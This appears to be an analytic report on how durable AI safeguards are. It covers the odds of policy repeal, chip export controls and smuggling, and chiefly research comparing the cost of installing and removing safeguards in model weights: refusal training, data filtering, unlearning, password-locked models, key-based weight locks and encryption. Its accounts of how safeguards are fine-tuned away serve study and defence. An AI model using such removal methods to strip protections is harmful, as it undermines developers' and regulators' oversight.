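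Statutory programmes and federal agencies can also end. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes are far from permanent, and that Congress is more likely to end or cut one when its party balance has shifted away from that of the Congress that created it. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62 per cent of the federal agencies created from 1946 onwards had ended by 1997.

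If a policy faces the same chance h of repeal every year, the chance that it survives t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ.

A policy with a 5 per cent chance of being reversed each year has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If the yearly risk is 20 per cent, that chance falls to 11 per cent. In practice, the risk varies over time and is highest when power changes hands. An executive order signed early in a president's term may be quite safe for three years and then face a large risk on inauguration day. A statute also faces that risk, but a new president usually needs Congress's agreement to repeal it.

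A rule lasts longer once people depend on it. A regulator's staff know the subject and will defend their work, as CAISI's survival suggests. Companies hire compliance officers whose jobs depend on the rule. The testing organisations in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would form a new industry whose income depended on the law. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire could also become an industry, even without a law.

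Established developers may also come to prefer the rule. Suppose a licence costs $50 million to obtain and $5 million a year to keep. Repeal would save a licensed company $5 million a year and a new competitor $55 million in its first year. If the rule keeps out a rival that would have taken more than $5 million a year of the licensed company's profits, that company is better off with the rule.

Few people so far have a stake in keeping the American measures of 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on agencies' existing funds, and that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the new office it has to lead. A programme with its own budget and staff would give more people a reason to object if a later president tried to close it.

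### What gets out during a lapse

A government can reinstate an export ban it has repealed, but it can't recover the chips exported in the meantime. If a ban lapsed for six months and previously barred buyers bought 20,000 advanced chips a month, they would still have 120,000 chips when the ban returned. Chips stay useful for training leading models for years, so the lapse could matter long afterward. Buyers who expect the ban to return will also order more while they can.

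Even a short lapse in a licensing law can have permanent effects if developers use it to publish model weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after launching the model. If chips shipped at a steady rate, a law in force nine years out of ten would stop nine-tenths of the shipments, but it might not stop any developer from publishing weights, because developers could wait until it lapsed.

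Delays before a rule starts have the same effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, and a developer could publish several generations of models in that time. The bill seems designed to address this problem, because the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, a hosted model, worldwide within hours because the weights had never left the company's servers. But anyone who had saved the model's answers in its first three days could still use them to train another model.

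### Smuggling

Smugglers evade export rules that remain in force. They buy chips through a company in a permitted country, then send them on with false papers or sell them to another intermediary. So little is known about this trade that CNAS's 2025 estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China the year before ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

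Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that chips had reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion.

Smugglers have to pay again for every chip. If customs officers seize a share s of shipments and the smuggler loses the full price P of each seized chip, a delivered chip costs on average

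P / (1 − s),

before bribes, transport and profit. With a $30,000 chip and one shipment in five seized, the cost rises to $37,500. Even if officers caught half of all shipments, it would only double to $60,000, which a buyer with no legal source might well accept. Seizures alone therefore make a ban expensive to evade but don't close off the supply. The threat of prison may deter sellers more than the lost chips do.

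The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where goods pass through physical chokepoints, because officials can track chips by serial number and inspect them at the buyer's site but can't do this with software.

Companies can legally avoid some of these rules. A company that can't import chips may be able to rent time on the same chips in another country. Rozenshtein explains that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software, and that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend them to remote use of controlled technology. American licences also don't bind a foreign developer that builds and publishes a model abroad.

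### The case for easy repeal

A rule that is hard to repeal will stay in force even if it turns out to be a mistake. There is a good argument that the Fable 5 restriction was a mistake. The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers who had got past the model's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. When Anthropic checked, weaker models could find the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have had evidence it didn't share. But if the company was right, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful model for over two weeks for almost no gain in safety. They got it back that quickly because one official could reverse the decision, whereas lifting a statutory ban would have required an act of Congress.

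Critics also worry about how a government could use lasting power over releases. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which might start with safety and later include limits on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving one political party early access to a new model before an election. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Allies of the administration deny that the dispute was connected to the June letter.

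Licensing can also protect the companies that helped design it. OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models in 2023, when it was already one of the few companies able to build them. High fixed costs lead established companies to defend a rule and also keep out newcomers, including some that might be more careful. A threshold based on computing power may also become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less.

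These objections apply more strongly to decisions about particular models, which need to be quick to reverse, than to a permanent legal framework for making those decisions. The Center for American Progress proposes that Congress let the government restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Anthropic has also called for a power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Under such a law, officials could correct a mistake like the Fable 5 order within days, but a new president could not abolish the system on the first day in office.

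## Why removal is usually cheaper than installation, and when it is not

Removing a safeguard from a model's weights has usually cost far less than installing it. The general argument for expecting this rests on four claims: the unwanted ability is still in the weights, the remover needs to succeed only once, other people can copy the result, and the remover can sacrifice much of what the developer had to preserve. Each claim holds for only some safeguards.

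### An ability that is still in the weights

It can take very little training to bring back a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to answer like a much weaker model. When they then fine-tuned the locked models without the password, a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also restored ability on others, including some locked with a different password.

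The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples were often wrong, the models recovered only part of their ability, no matter how many examples were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs someone to judge answers but not to write them, often worked as well. Someone who can neither write nor recognise a good answer would have more trouble.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives a pretrained model. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 200 bytes. That is far too little to teach a model a new subject, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

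Removing a safety measure is usually easier than installing it, but not when the model never had the harmful ability. This is why data filtering has held up better than refusal training and most unlearning.

### One success against every attempt

A developer has to block every way of removing a safeguard, while a remover needs only one that works. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can see or limit the attempts. On a hosted service, a failed attempt can get the customer banned. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the developer catches a failed one with probability d, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

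p / [ p + (1 − p)d ].

If p is 1 per cent and d is 10 per cent, that chance is about 9 per cent. Someone who has the weights does not face this limit and is almost certain to succeed with enough independent attempts.

Someone removing a safety measure also has to be able to tell whether the removal worked. This is easy with refusals, because the model either answers or doesn't. It is much harder when the measure erased the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, because the model may answer fluently and still be wrong.

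### Copying the result

Once somebody uploads a model with a safeguard removed, everyone else can download it instead of repeating the work. But someone has to pay for the first removal and then choose to share the result. A government that spent millions on removing a safeguard might well keep the model to itself. Copying doesn't help with controls that people have to remove chip by chip.

Developers benefit from copying too. They install a safeguard once and every download includes it, and they can reuse a classifier or a training method in the next model. Copying means that only one person has to pay to remove a safeguard, but it doesn't make that first removal cheaper than installation.

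### What the remover can give up

A developer who installs a safeguard by removing dangerous biology knowledge from a model has to preserve its abilities in medicine, programming, languages and everything else that customers use. Much of the difficulty of installation comes from this. Casper and colleagues note that when a safeguard added after pretraining withstands repeated fine-tuning, the model has usually lost a good deal of general knowledge and fluency. Someone who removes a safeguard to get help with one subject can accept a model that has become worse at French or poetry.

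How much of a model's usefulness someone can give up to remove a safety measure depends on what they want the model for. Somebody planning an attack still needs a model that can reason, follow instructions and notice mistakes. A company that wants a general assistant without refusals needs nearly everything the developer wanted.

### The information argument

Stopping a model from suppressing what it knows takes less information than teaching it what it lacks. If a model could only refuse or answer, one bit would be enough to switch it from refusing to answering. A model that lacks 1,000 facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers, needs 10 bits per fact, or 10,000 bits in all.

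Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. Like Ji and colleagues, they treat a model as a program for compressing text. They count the bits the model needs for each training answer just before it trains on that answer, and subtract the average number that the finished model needs for a new answer:

excess description length = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L),

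where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for training example i and L is the finished model's average. Suppose a model needs 10 bits per answer before training and 2 afterwards. If the first example is enough to bring the figure down to 2, the total is 8 bits. If the figure falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 4,000 bits, even though the model starts and finishes at the same level.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. The results for safeguards fit this pattern. Six updates undid most of one model's refusals, while training on 305 million tokens of biology did not fully undo the effect of the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

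### When missing information is cheap

The number of bits doesn't measure how hard they are to obtain. Much of the science that a filter removes is public, so someone undoing the filtering can download it and train the model on it, or let the model look it up. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be at a disadvantage, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

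A model may also work out a removed subject from what remains in its training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from short bits of it that occasionally appeared in its English training documents. A filter that removes whole documents about a subject can similarly leave sentences about it in documents on other topics.

A more fundamental objection is that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it almost at once. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove this with a model that has a single weight, a. The input X is either −1 or +1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model answers aX. At a = 0 it answers 0 every time, so its output reveals nothing about the correct answer. Its loss is

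½(a − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and every answer is then correct. The model knew nothing about the task, but its structure already suited it. A large model trained on general biology may likewise be well prepared to learn the part that a filter removed.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the published *Deep Ignorance* models. As SpecDef showed, two sets of weights can give the same answers but learn at very different speeds. After 293 updates, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent accuracy on the questions used in fine-tuning, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. A version of the filtered model with different weights but the same initial answers reached 69.3 per cent. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering.

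Their own results on new questions are less damaging to filtering. The unfiltered model scored 60.0 per cent, while the filtered model scored 45.3 per cent in its original form and 54.0 per cent in the equivalent one. More than half of the gap disappeared, but six points remained, and that remainder is uncertain because each test was run only three times. Still, the experiment shows that the number of training steps a filter withstands depends partly on something other than missing knowledge, and that a remover can change that other factor with little effort.

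### The retraining ceiling

No safeguard in a model's weights can cost more to remove than it costs to build or obtain an equivalent model without it. If T is the cost of training one and A is the cost of getting one elsewhere, then

R ≤ min(T, A).

Instead of removing a safeguard, someone could get another model that lacks it. The replacement only has to match the original for their purpose, so a smaller model may do. Getting one costs almost nothing if another developer has published a similar model without the safeguard. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* (Rosati and colleagues) proves a limit on defences that slow training, but it excludes attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch or train a copy on the original model's answers. No change to the original's weights would stop these attackers.

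Even with the ceiling, removal can take more computation than installation. The most thorough filter in *Deep Ignorance* used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training. If removing it took as much computation as retraining the model, removal would take about 120 times as much as installation (R/I ≈ 120).

A filtered model still has everything else it learned, though, so the practical upper limit is lower. Even the strictest filter removed only about 42 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens in the main training text. Training the finished model on those 42 billion tokens would take about 8 per cent of the original computation, or around nine times as much as the filter used. The longest removal test used a fifteenth as much computation as the filter and did not fully succeed. For someone who already has the removed text, R/I for this filter is therefore probably between 1/15 and 9.

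The ceiling on the cost of removal also falls as training gets cheaper. Retraining one of these models costs about $62,500. If costs fell by a factor of 1.4 a year, retraining would cost about $22,800 in three years. If they fell by a factor of 4.2 a year, it would cost about $840.

### Falling prices and growing models

A rough calculation from 2026 asks how strong a safeguard has to be to stay out of reach for a few years. If the cost of removal falls by a factor g each year, then keeping it above a budget B for t years requires a cost today of at least

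B × gᵗ.

To stay above a group's $10,000 budget for three years, removal would have to cost about $27,000 today if prices fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate at which hardware improves. If better algorithms raise that factor to 4.2, removal would have to cost about $741,000 today. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood only about $200 of fine-tuning.

Those models were small, and removal should cost more on larger ones. The calculation assumes a power law,

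C = C₀ (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the known cost at N₀ weights, N is the size of the larger model and k sets how fast the cost rises. Starting from $200 at 7 billion weights, k would have to reach these values to meet the three-year target:

| Model size | k needed if costs fall 1.4 times a year | k needed if costs fall 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
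| 3 trillion | 0.8 | 1.4 |

If the remover needs the same number of tokens at every model size, k is 1, because the computation per token is proportional to the number of weights. It could be lower, since larger models learn from fewer examples and can infer more from related knowledge. It could also be higher, since filtering leaves larger models further behind their unfiltered counterparts.

When the calculation appeared, there seemed to be no published measurements of k. Some now exist. Glarou and Jaggi counted the medical tokens needed to undo four safeguards on models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights, a ninefold range. Multiplying tokens by model size gives the computation, and comparing the smallest model with the largest gives k:

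| Safeguard | Change in tokens needed | k |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.8 times | 0.9 |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.9 times | 0.9 |
| Filtering out words and phrases | 1.4 times | 1.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 5.4 times | 1.8 |

The same calculation for the viral proteins that Maiwald and colleagues filtered out gives a k of about 1.3. Filtering and unlearning therefore seem to scale roughly in proportion to model size, which falls short of most of the values in the first table, while suppression does much better.

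A high k does not make removal expensive if the starting cost is tiny. Undoing suppression on the largest of Glarou and Jaggi's models took about a thousandth of the computation in the *Deep Ignorance* test, or between 5 and 20 cents. If k stayed at 1.8 up to 700 billion weights, removal would cost roughly $5,000 to $20,000, still below the $27,000 target. This estimate extrapolates a very long way from four small models, each trained once. Glarou and Jaggi also used gentler suppression on the largest model, which may have lowered k. They measured how well the models predicted medical papers. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model still scored below the filtered one after a much longer attack, so suppression may be harder to undo than these costs suggest.

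The effort a developer needs to install a safeguard also changes with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training it takes to reduce an automated attack's success rate to a set target. Across three tasks, the amount needed rose with model size to the power of 0.35 to 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about two to four times as much. If the effort needed for removal rose in proportion to model size, R/I would rise, in the developer's favor, as models grew. But that training protects against hostile prompts, not changes to the weights, and nobody seems to have measured how both installation and removal scale for the same safeguard.

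The calculation has other weak points. The $200 attack did not fully succeed, so the true starting cost is higher. A group that can pay for a laboratory to make a weapon also may not be deterred by a $10,000 computing bill.

Computing may also be a small part of the cost of removing a safeguard. Suppose removal takes $200 of chip time and 40 hours of an engineer's work at $150 an hour, for a total of $6,200. If an AI agent can do the engineering for $100, the total falls to $300 without any change in chip prices or the safeguard.

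### Where the defender can gain an advantage

Missing data gives the defender an advantage until somebody collects and shares it. A secret can give the defender a much larger advantage, because the developer can create it with almost no effort and an outsider may have no practical way to guess it.

Greenblatt and colleagues showed that a password in the prompt is a poor way to lock an ability, because fine-tuning can bring out the ability without the password. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a key that specifies how to rearrange about 5 per cent of the model's weights. The published model works as an ordinary language model, and rearranging its weights with the key gives it an extra ability. The developer has to train both arrangements from the start, which adds about 5 per cent to the computation.

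In one test, researchers taught the locked part of a model 400 facts about invented people. They then fine-tuned the public version, without the key, on half of the facts, and it answered none of the questions about the other half. Even 90 per cent of the key was almost useless. By contrast, in the test by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on some problems had unlocked others.

These models had at most 650 million weights. El Feghali and colleagues tried only three kinds of attack on the lock and have no mathematical proof that it is secure. The locked weights were also partly recognisable, though this did not reveal how to rearrange them.

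Even a perfect lock of this kind would only make restoring the ability as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. In the test, the public version learned the facts it was given as quickly as an ordinary model did, so someone with the right data could ignore the lock and teach the model directly.

Keys also leak, and the key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, small enough to email. If 100 organisations hold it and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 63 per cent. After a leak, anyone with the weights could remove the safety measure for free.

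Building the key into hardware makes it harder to pass on. In *LLA* (2025), an AI chip contains a secret key, and a model prepared for that key works badly on chips without it. The method needs no extra training. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) keeps a small set of essential weights inside a secure part of a processor, but its tests cover models that classify images and text, not models that generate text. As with other chip controls, the protection is much weaker if every chip shares the same secret.

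Laws that need many parties to agree are hard to remove for a different reason. If repeal needs the consent of three bodies, and each independently has a one in two chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is one in eight. Passing the law was just as hard, because the same three bodies had to agree to it. But once the law has passed, its defenders have an advantage because it stays in force when nobody acts.

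### What encryption could offer

Encryption is the best-known case of a large advantage for the defender. Each extra bit in a well-designed key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds very little work for people who have the key. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values.

Ordinary encryption protects a model in storage, but a user's computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the user can then copy them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by calculating with encrypted numbers. For instance, a computer can add encrypted versions of 2 and 3 to get an encrypted 5 without decrypting any of them. Users could run an encrypted model themselves but could not read its weights or fine-tune its refusals away.

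Current systems can handle only models thousands of times smaller than a leading language model. The developer would also have to encrypt every question, so the user would lose much of the independence that open weights normally provide.

Program obfuscation would go further by letting people run a model freely while hiding how it works inside. Cryptographers have shown that a form of this is possible under certain mathematical assumptions, but the known methods are far too slow for a language model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses encrypting a model so that only authorised users have the key needed to modify it, and calls such methods early-stage and technically demanding. None of these methods would stop someone from training another model on the protected model's answers, so the retraining ceiling would still apply.

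### When high removal cost does harm

A safeguard that is hard to remove is also hard to correct. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock that makes a model harder to fine-tune for any purpose but still lets people run and inspect it. The lock would slow down someone trying to remove refusals, but it would equally slow down a hospital trying to fix a dangerous error in the model's medical advice or a researcher trying to remove a bias.

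Mistakes in choosing what to suppress can also become harder to fix. Glarou and Jaggi point out that when a classifier wrongly flags a useful document, filtering only keeps the model from learning from it, while suppression trains the model against it. The better suppression resists relearning, the more training it would take to restore the lost knowledge.

Missing knowledge can also interfere with later corrections. In Rathi and Radford's refusal test, the model trained on data with whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, perhaps because it had trouble telling the two apart.

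Ideally, a safeguard would be easy to remove for those who should be able to correct it and hard to remove for everyone else. A developer that keeps an earlier version of the model or holds a secret key can remove the safeguard more easily than others can. This also gives the developer power over everyone who uses the model, because they can correct a mistake only if the developer agrees. If the developer went out of business or lost the key, a hospital with a downloaded copy would have as much trouble removing the safeguard as an attacker would.
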